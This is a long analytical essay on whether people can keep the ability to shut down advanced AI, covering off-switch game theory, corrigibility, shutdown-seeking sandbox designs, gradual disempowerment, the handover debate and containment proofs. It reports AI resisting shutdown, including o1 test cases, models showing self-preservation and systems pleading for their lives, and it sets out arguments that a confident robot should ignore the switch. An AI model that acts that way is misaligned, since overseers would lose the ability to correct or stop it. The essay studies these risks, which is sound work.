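| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

When the robot leans towards acting, it should defer only if it believes that the human makes fewer mistakes than it does. The threshold is 1 − *q*, the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is mistaken. At 60 per cent confidence, it should defer to someone who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. In this model, a machine that is confident in its own judgement has little reason to defer, whether or not that confidence is justified.

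The original paper derives a more general rule. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². Then the advantage of deferring over its next-best option is

Δ = σ²*R* − |μ|*C*,

where *R* measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the action's real worth, and *C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discerning human favour deference. A strong prior opinion and a high chance of interference count against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. At the extreme, the robot has no uncertainty and the human sometimes errs, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that deferring is then never the best option.

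Refusing to defer to a human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and observe that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would struggle to understand a fault, let alone respond to it. The worry is that a superintelligence might come to see all people as the car sees the toddler. If its judgment really were that much better than ours, then under their model it would be right to ignore the switch.

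### How much uncertainty can engineers build in?

If uncertainty makes machines defer to people, engineers could try to keep them permanently unsure about what is good. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and that the loss grows more quickly when the robot has many actions to choose from. Commercial pressure would therefore favour confident machines. In their model, the human is also the robot's only source of information about what is good. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

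Neth's criticism is more damaging because it needs only rare errors. In an example from Russell, an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob believes that the booking is worth anything between −10 and +90 to Alice, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice raises this to only 40.5, because her veto would prevent only a few mildly bad outcomes. But her answer might sometimes misrepresent her preferences, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she deceives herself. Neth calculates that if this happens more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. The threshold is much lower than in the ±10 example because Alice could lose up to 90 from a mistaken refusal but at most 10 from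 a mistaken approval.

Even a machine that values information may not defer. Rob would be happy to hear Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked, but deferring means having to follow her answer. Neth adds that some machines might not value the information, for instance if their designers made them especially averse to worst cases, which can include being misled by evidence.

The off-switch game was supposed to spare engineers from having to specify human values correctly, since a robot that got them wrong would still let people correct it. If people can send misleading signals, however, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, and Neth thinks those are presumably as hard to specify as the values themselves. Neth allows that the robot might still defer most of the time. But Russell wanted a guarantee, and a single refusal could do permanent harm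 if the robot's action is irreversible.

### Corrigibility

Another approach is to build a willingness to stop into the machine's preferences. In 2015, Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, named this aim corrigibility. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without working against them. They struggled to add this property to a machine's goal without changing how the machine behaves the rest of the time.

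Suppose a machine expects to earn 9 points by finishing its task, and engineers also award it points for shutting down when someone presses a button. The machine gains by blocking the button if the award is 8, and by getting someone to press it if the award is 10. An award of exactly 9 makes it indifferent, so it has no reason to block the button or to protect it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this indifference was the best the 2015 work could achieve.

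In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley writes that a full solution requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since a machine that does nothing meets the other two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that many researchers have found it difficult to make agents both useful and possible to shut down.

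Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor rank the two as equal. An agent could prefer doing its job well to doing it badly on any given day, yet have no preference between stopping on Monday and stopping on Friday. This is more robust than indifference, because a small bonus for reaching Friday would lead an indifferent agent to resist a Monday shutdown, but would not necessarily have that effect on an agent that does not compare the two options. Clark acknowledges that the self-preservation argument does not apply to such an agent, because the argument assumes that a machine can rank every outcome on one scale.

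It is uncertain whether incomplete preferences would last. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would remove their own irrationalities, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing. The example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles forever. But those preferences are circular, and an agent whose preferences are merely incomplete does not have to behave this way. The pressure Omohundro described towards ranking all options on a single scale is therefore weaker against Thornley's design than it first appears.

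*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps numerical scores but uses several. One of them, which is unrelated to the task, gives the agent +1 for submitting an action for approval and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Another part of the design rewards truthful communication, so that the agent has no incentive to deceive people into pressing the button. Designs like these show that the premise about the machine's goal need not hold. But their proofs apply only to agents that have the specified preferences, and engineers would still need a way to train a model to have them.

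### Machines that seek shutdown

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examines a stranger design, which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have also explored. Engineers make shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second choice, rather than trying to make it tolerate shutdown. The system works while it is too weak to shut itself down, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it uses its new ability to switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens at a certain pressure.

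In Conitzer's version, the machine sits inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. Engineers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak. Any ability that would worry them should also offer a quick way through the inner wall. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the machine down when it visits. If the machine gained unrestricted access to the web, its best move would be to visit that page. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about how other minds work that are easier to solve than manipulating a person.

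Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous system, but only under strong assumptions. Engineers must anticipate every dangerous ability. Capability must rise without large jumps, so that engineers test a system able to reach the button before they build one able to break the outer wall. The system must press the button at the first opportunity, without first changing the world to guarantee its shutdown or building other AI systems to check that the shutdown worked. People must then stop building more powerful systems.

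The last assumption is vulnerable to the human weaknesses that Yudkowsky and Soares complain about. After a system shut itself down, its owners might strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, and competition could push them to do so repeatedly. Conitzer also warns that people might come to depend on a system that has never managed to reach the button, only for it to reach the button one day and shut itself down. Conitzer therefore recommends the design as one tool among others and warns that it should not encourage anyone to rush ahead.

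### Training models to accept correction

Developers of present models use a less formal method: they reward a model during training for following instructions and accepting correction, and hope that it will behave the same way in situations it has not met. Omohundro wrote that the drives he described would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and this training is a direct attempt to counteract them. It does not require anyone to write down a utility function, and developers can apply it to existing systems.

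The weakness of training is that it shapes behaviour only in the cases developers think to include. Conitzer warns that a model may appear to have learned the right objective but depart from it in situations its tests did not cover. The model has also been trained to complete its tasks, which conflicts with an order to stop. In safety tests of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, the training to finish the task sometimes prevailed, though according to Hastings-Woodhouse this happened in a small percentage of cases, after testers had strongly prompted the model to achieve its goal at all costs.

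## The case that people will become unable or unwilling to use the switch

Training an AI system to accept shutdown achieves little if nobody will order the shutdown. A society could own every data centre, run only obedient AI systems and still never switch them off. People might depend on the systems too much to stop them, might have chosen to give them the final say, or might come to think that switching them off is wrong. In all three cases, people would be technically able to stop the AI but would lack the authority or willingness to do so.

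### Machines too useful to stop

The English writer Samuel Butler described the problem of dependence in 1863, in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. Butler thought that machines were evolving much faster than people and called for every machine to be destroyed. If readers replied that this was impossible, he wrote, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done". In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a country destroy their recent inventions after reading a treatise, which warns that people suddenly deprived of all machines and all knowledge of mechanics would die out within six weeks.

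Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), was more worried about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that people may react too slowly to control a fast machine, like a driver who brakes only after the car has hit the wall. Supervisors of such a machine can either slow it down and lose much of its value, or trust it.

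*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, likens AI that an economy has come to rely on to a power grid that is too disruptive to shut off. An engineer can shut down a grid, but water pumps, hospitals and telephones would soon fail. Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply turn the computers off.

Dependence on an AI system also raises the amount of evidence people need before they switch it off. Suppose that the system's failure would do $1 billion of damage, and that stopping it would cost $10 million in lost business. A manager should stop it once the chance of failure passes 1 per cent. If the company then lays off the staff who could do the work by hand, stopping the system might cost $300 million, and the manager should wait until the chance passes 30 per cent. The system is no safer than before, but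 the manager now needs much stronger evidence that something is wrong, and may not have it until it is too late to prevent the damage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes handing work to AI from permanently losing influence over it. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They lose influence permanently only when none of these gives them a realistic way to regain it.

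### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest account of how a whole society could reach that point is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Its title is now the usual name for the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work on which institutions used to need people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and produce ideas.
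2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that replace people gain an advantage over those that refuse.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little by ignoring its citizens.
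5. Losing influence in one area weakens people in the others. Wealth from automated businesses can buy political power, for example, and AI-made media can shape what voters want.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

This scenario could happen even if every AI system did just what its owner asked and every owner had a good reason for asking. Earlier machines also displaced workers, but those workers could generally move to jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people for nearly all jobs, including any new ones.

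People might also stop understanding the institutions they are supposed to control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could then have a working off-switch but not know when to use it.

Critics object most often to the fourth step. If AI systems do what their owners want, people can ask them to warn of this process and help resist it. People would also own the machines and could live on the profits. Pensioners do no paid work, yet few politicians dare to ignore them. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensions and property depend on state enforcement, and that today's state still relies on other people's labour. Honest advice from an AI may not help much either, because a company that alone holds back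 from automating loses business this year, even if the AI has told it that automation will weaken everyone in the long run.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether people keep their rights when their government doesn't need their money. Some rulers with oil money have not needed their citizens' taxes and have granted them few rights. But Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's financial need for its people. Norway's example is weaker evidence about AI, because the country still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers.

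Another objection is that societies will have decades to notice and respond if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, organisations adopt AI slowly. But slow change also gives people time to retire, forget their skills and get used to the new arrangement, and it may never produce an event alarming enough to make anyone act. Each step of the mechanism is plausible, but the last, in which the loss of human influence becomes irreversible, is the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect it, but no historical case in which people lost influence over every institution at once.

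### The handover dispute

People could also give up control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handover", a vision in which humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort. Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred future, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

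Some people want a handover to AI, while others only expect one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard in October 2026 that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball as saying that people agree on this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture published by OpenAI, Ball notes that the views are personal.

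The dispute became public on 25 November, when the news outlet Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a report on opinions inside Anthropic. It cited people familiar with internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report linked this view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Mills also reported Amodei's view that people will often prefer "to stay in charge", even where AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control in public, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

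Amodei rejected the report the same day, in a post that Nash (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. He argued that defenders of autocracy have for millennia promised faster and better decisions than democracy can make. Even if they were right, which he doubts, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governance from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he considers often desirable but sometimes not worth the drawbacks.

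Readers disagreed about whether the denial settled the matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios told Castro that it stood by its report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the Axios framing uncharitable at best and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. His *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's Jan Leike disavows handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably implies support for handoverism and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The journalist Garrison Lovely instead argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that building machines to replace people is itself undemocratic,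 because nobody voted for it.

Amodei has publicly favoured giving AI some important decisions but has plainly rejected giving it political authority. The views of Anthropic's employees are harder to establish, because the sources are anonymous and Axios gave no count. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies.

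Castro reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* event in November. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

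Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. The company suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal also does little about dependence, because people can come to rely completely on a model well below any limit on intelligence.

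### The arguments for and against handing over

The simplest argument for handing control to AI is that the better decision-maker should decide. As Mills describes the reasoning, once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. If the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, more people die when humans insist on driving.

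A stronger version of the argument compares handing control to a superintelligence with the alternatives. People who kept the final say would either approve recommendations they did not understand, leaving them in control only in name, or overrule a better judge and do harm. Whoever held the switch would also have enormous power over everyone else, and human rulers have often abused much less power. The blogger Scott Alexander, as quoted by Teslo, would prefer to let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but every alternative he has found seems to him at least as bad or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

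The comparison with self-driving cars is too weak to justify handing control of a civilisation to a machine. Engineers can measure a car's safety over millions of journeys, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road if its record worsens. A civilisation has only one future, so nobody can gather similar evidence about entrusting it to a machine. The case for letting a car drive also assumes that a passenger has chosen the destination. Even if a machine is better than people at achieving goals, that does not give it the right to choose goals for those who disagree.

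Alexander's argument also depends mostly on his proviso. Teslo asks how people could ever determine that an AI is benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. If a test for benevolence gave the wrong answer, nobody could correct the mistake after a permanent handover. Keeping an off-switch protects against that error, and is worthwhile unless the test is almost perfect or the switch itself is very dangerous. Supporters of handover therefore have their strongest case where they can show that human control is the greater danger, for instance because a dictator would hold the switch.

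Most of the executives in this dispute accept Amodei's distinction between automating tasks and surrendering authority. Mowshowitz reports that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI, but expects them to lose it quickly on the present path. Amodei's distinction gives little protection against gradual disempowerment, which happens one task at a time. A government could oppose surrendering authority to AI in principle and still automate its tax office, courts and army, each for a good reason, until it could no longer govern without AI.

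### Whether shutdown could wrong a machine

The moral objection to shutdown is that some AI systems may come to have interests of their own. On this view, if a system could suffer or had projects that mattered to it, people would owe it some consideration, as they do animals. Switching it off against its will might wrong it, so people should sometimes refrain. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant agency in the near future. They do not claim that any system already qualifies, but they recommend that companies start assessing whether their systems do.

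Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has warned against granting AI systems rights. In an interview with the *Guardian* at the end of 2025, he said that models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. He compared it to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. Part of his worry is that people readily feel that a fluent chatbot is conscious, whether or not it is. People do not need a theory of consciousness to object to losing a model, as users did when OpenAI withdrew a popular one in 2025.

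Bengio's conclusion holds for some rights but not others. A right never to be switched off would remove the off-switch, but a right against pointless cruelty would still allow shutdown, just as laws against mistreating dogs allow the authorities to put down a dangerous one. Even humans, who have the strongest legal rights, may be arrested, quarantined or stopped by force when they endanger others. The law could therefore still allow a system with full moral status to be shut down in an emergency, though its owners would need a better reason than convenience.

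Shutting down a model also doesn't have to destroy it. If the developer keeps the weights, someone can run the model again, so the closest human comparison may be a coma or a long sleep. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Such promises weaken the moral objection to stopping a model that might have interests, which makes it easier to stop. They also create a security risk, because someone could steal the stored weights.

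Moral reluctance has the least evidence of the three routes, but it could quickly become important if many people grew attached to systems that asked for protection. An AI system could learn to plead for its life because pleading works, even if it had no interests.

### How dependent people are already

Surveys of how many businesses or employees use AI are weak evidence of dependence, because someone who uses a tool every day may manage well without it. The makers of AI are probably among its most dependent users. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026 and speeds up the development of the next model. This shows how much work the company has delegated, but not how well its engineers would cope if they had to take it back.

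Sudden withdrawals are better evidence. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the block rose. Within days, the programmers could evidently manage without normal access to ChatGPT, although some had probably got around the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had reorganised their work around it.

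Outages of ordinary software show what deeper dependence looks like. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud service disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites around the world for about 15 hours. These outages are relevant to AI because AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure, and because many of the organisations affected had not realised how much they relied on a single supplier.

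These outages were accidents that engineers were trying to end. A deliberate shutdown should come with a plan, but it might have to last for months. Organisations that can improvise for a day may run out of staff, stock or patience within two weeks, so short interruptions probably understate the harm a long one would do.

People who rely on AI may lose skills before anyone notices. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop suggests that doctors who had grown used to the AI became less alert without it. But the study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or in the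 doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with access to a standard chatbot solved 48 per cent more maths practice problems than those without one. When the researchers took it away for an exam, those pupils scored 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers. They did even better on the practice problems and did not score significantly worse in the exam. So the harm came from the tool's design, which developers can change. This experiment was about failing to learn a skill, while the Polish study was about losing one. Both could happen in the same profession if experts lose their skills and trainees never develop them.

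Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, gradually switching off the automation. The pilots' ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that watching a machine does little to preserve the judgement needed to take over from it.

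These findings show that dependence on AI is real, uneven and so far mostly reversible. None of them shows a society unable to stop its AI, but they do show that a few months of use can weaken people's performance without the tool. That is far less time than the decades organisations usually take to adopt a technology fully.

### Keeping the switch affordable

An organisation can make its AI easier to switch off by planning for a shutdown while it still has other ways to do the work. The most direct method is to keep a fallback, such as older software, a simpler model or a manual procedure, that can do the essential part of the job. The fallback has to be independent of what it replaces. A second AI supplier, for instance, is a poor fallback if it rents the same data centre as the first.

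Banking regulators have already dealt with institutions that were too important to close. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required the largest banks to write plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills. European rules that took effect in January 2025 require banks to have strategies for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. Similar plans for AI would list the functions that must continue, who would perform them and how long the change would take. Someone would have to test these plans, because they may not work in practice.

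Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build services that keep running without them. A hospital could do something similar on a small scale by having its radiologists read a random sample of scans without AI every week. The exercise would preserve their skill, measure how far it had declined and show how many extra staff the hospital would need if the AI were shut down.

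Retaining expertise means paying people to practise something that a machine does better. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellite positioning made it seem obsolete, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. A company whose rivals have dismissed their human experts will find this expense much harder to justify than a navy does. It has to pay its experts every year, while most of the benefit of society still being able to switch off its AI goes to others. Competition will therefore tend to lead companies to dismiss these experts unless regulators require every company to keep them, or customers and insurers are willing to pay for them.

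## The case against certainty in either direction

People who reject certainty on both sides point out that "always" has no end date and that any safeguard on the off-switch can lapse. For example, regulators who make companies keep their human experts this decade may stop doing so in the next. These skeptics can accept much of what optimists say about present systems and what pessimists say about future ones, but they deny that either set of arguments can support a confident claim about every year to come.

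### How a small yearly risk adds up

Let *p* be the hazard rate, the chance that people lose the off-switch in a given year if they have not lost it before. If *p* is constant, the chance that they still have the switch after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, they have a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a millennium. At 1 per cent a year, their chance of keeping it for a century is 37 per cent.

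Adding countries has the same effect as adding years. If ten countries each run an independent risk of 0.1 per cent a year of losing the ability to switch off advanced AI, the chance that all ten keep it for a century is again 37 per cent.

The yearly hazard could change. It might rise as AI systems become more capable and people rely on them more. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by 5 per cent of its value each year, the chance of keeping the switch for a century is about 7 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent if the hazard stays constant. It might instead fall as engineers and regulators learn from their mistakes. People have some chance of keeping the switch forever only if the sum of all the yearly hazards is finite and no single year's hazard is 100 per cent. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 2 per cent of its value each year, the sum is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5,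 which leaves about a 61 per cent chance of never losing the switch.

A hazard can also shrink too slowly to prevent the eventual loss of the switch. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so people are certain to lose the switch eventually. Yet they would have an 87 per cent chance of still holding it after a million years, so no government would regard the eventual loss as a problem.

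It is harder to justify certainty that people will always be able to switch off advanced AI than certainty that they will eventually lose that ability, because the chance of losing it would have to be zero in every future year. To be certain of eventual loss, one has to know only that the yearly chance will not fall fast enough to leave any possibility of keeping the ability forever. But that is still a claim about future centuries, including ones in which people might have stopped building dangerous systems.

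Uncertainty about the hazard also makes a large difference to the chance of keeping the switch. If someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year, people have almost no chance of keeping the switch for a thousand years in the first case and a 90 per cent chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 45 per cent. Averaging the two hazards first, to about 0.5 per cent a year, would wrongly give a chance of less than 1 per cent. Each year without a loss would be some evidence for the lower hazard, as decades without nuclear war are some evidence about the risk of one.

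The calculation so far treats every loss as final. But a country that had grown too dependent on its AI might rebuild its alternatives, and engineers might eventually clear a rogue program from the machines it had spread to. Suppose each year people have a 1 per cent chance of losing the switch if they hold it, and a 10 per cent chance of regaining it if they don't. In the long run they would hold it for 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent, of the time. They would lose it about nine times in a thousand years, for an average of ten years each time, so they would neither always have it nor lose it for good. But if one loss in twenty were permanent, they would have an even chance of losing the switch for good within about 1,500 years.

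### Doubting one's own argument

Someone might reply that the true hazard is zero, or so close to it that the centuries don't matter, and offer an argument to prove it. The trouble is that the argument might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe has really calculated its probability *if the argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is

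P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the risk of losing the ability to switch off advanced AI is one in a million if a particular argument is sound, and 10 per cent if it is flawed. If the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 per cent, to the overall risk, which is a thousand times the original estimate. With the same chance of a flaw, an argument that loss is impossible would still leave a risk of 0.1 per cent.

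Particle physics offers an extreme example of certainty. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, a physicist spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake, so the figure is a poor measure of how safe the collider is.

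Arguments about future machines are probably flawed more than 1 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in top journals do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on them. People can check the results in both of those fields, but nobody has been able to test an argument about how a superintelligence would behave.

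The same step applies to a prediction of certain loss. An argument might put the chance of losing the ability to switch off advanced AI at 99.99 per cent. If the argument has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk is 30 per cent if it is not, the combined chance of loss is about 93 per cent. That is still alarming, but the chance of keeping the ability has risen from one in 10,000 to about one in 14. Ord and colleagues note that their method barely changes a moderate estimate such as 10 per cent. The method undermines extreme confidence, but it does not show that a moderate estimate is correct.

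The 30 per cent in that example is a guess about what happens if the argument fails, and it should not be zero. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about machines resisting shutdown, people could still come to depend on AI too much to switch it off. An optimist can justify more confidence with several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 per cent. The optimists' reasons are partly independent, but a system much better than people at planning and persuasion would weaken more than one of them at once.

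### Has anyone proved that control is impossible?

A mathematical proof would leave much less room for this kind of doubt. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer one, which a journal published in 2021. It rests on the halting problem: given a program and its input, say whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program. The new proof goes as follows:

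1. Suppose that someone had a checker that could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program does harm if T halts, and does none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether T halts.
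5. Since this would work for any T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody could contain it, because containing it would require knowing when it was about to do harm.

The proof rules out a checker that is right about *every possible* program. Engineers need to check only the program they plan to run, and they can write it to be easy to check. They can also refuse to run any program that a checker hasn't proved safe, which would exclude all harmful programs but also many harmless ones.

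Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe how this might work for AI. They agree that no procedure can verify every system. But if engineers start with components they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, they can build an unlimited number of safe systems. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation and then stops, so a filter can inspect each output and replace a bad one with something harmless. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

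Their design has serious limits. The filter needs an exact definition of harm, which nobody has written. Checking every possible input soon becomes infeasible, because the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that guaranteeing that a system will halt makes it checkable in principle but does not make it safe. A counter is also of little use if the agent can alter it or has already started a copy elsewhere.

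Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the general reply. They wrote that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change cannot be restricted in this way. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering, and their theorem does not prove it.

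A problem that is undecidable for programs in general can still be solved for particular ones, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols, or on another definition runs longest, before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the answer was unknown even for machines with five internal states, because every attempt to prove that about 40 of them never halt had failed. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and proved that the longest-running one that does takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains undecidable. The case also gives pessimists some support, since this was the first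 new value in over 40 years and a frontier model is vastly more complicated than a five-state machine.

The theorem has even less to do with switching a machine off. It concerns predicting harm, which affects whether people notice a problem in time, but someone can cut the power without predicting anything. A computer can stop any program after a million steps, even if no one can tell whether it would otherwise run forever.

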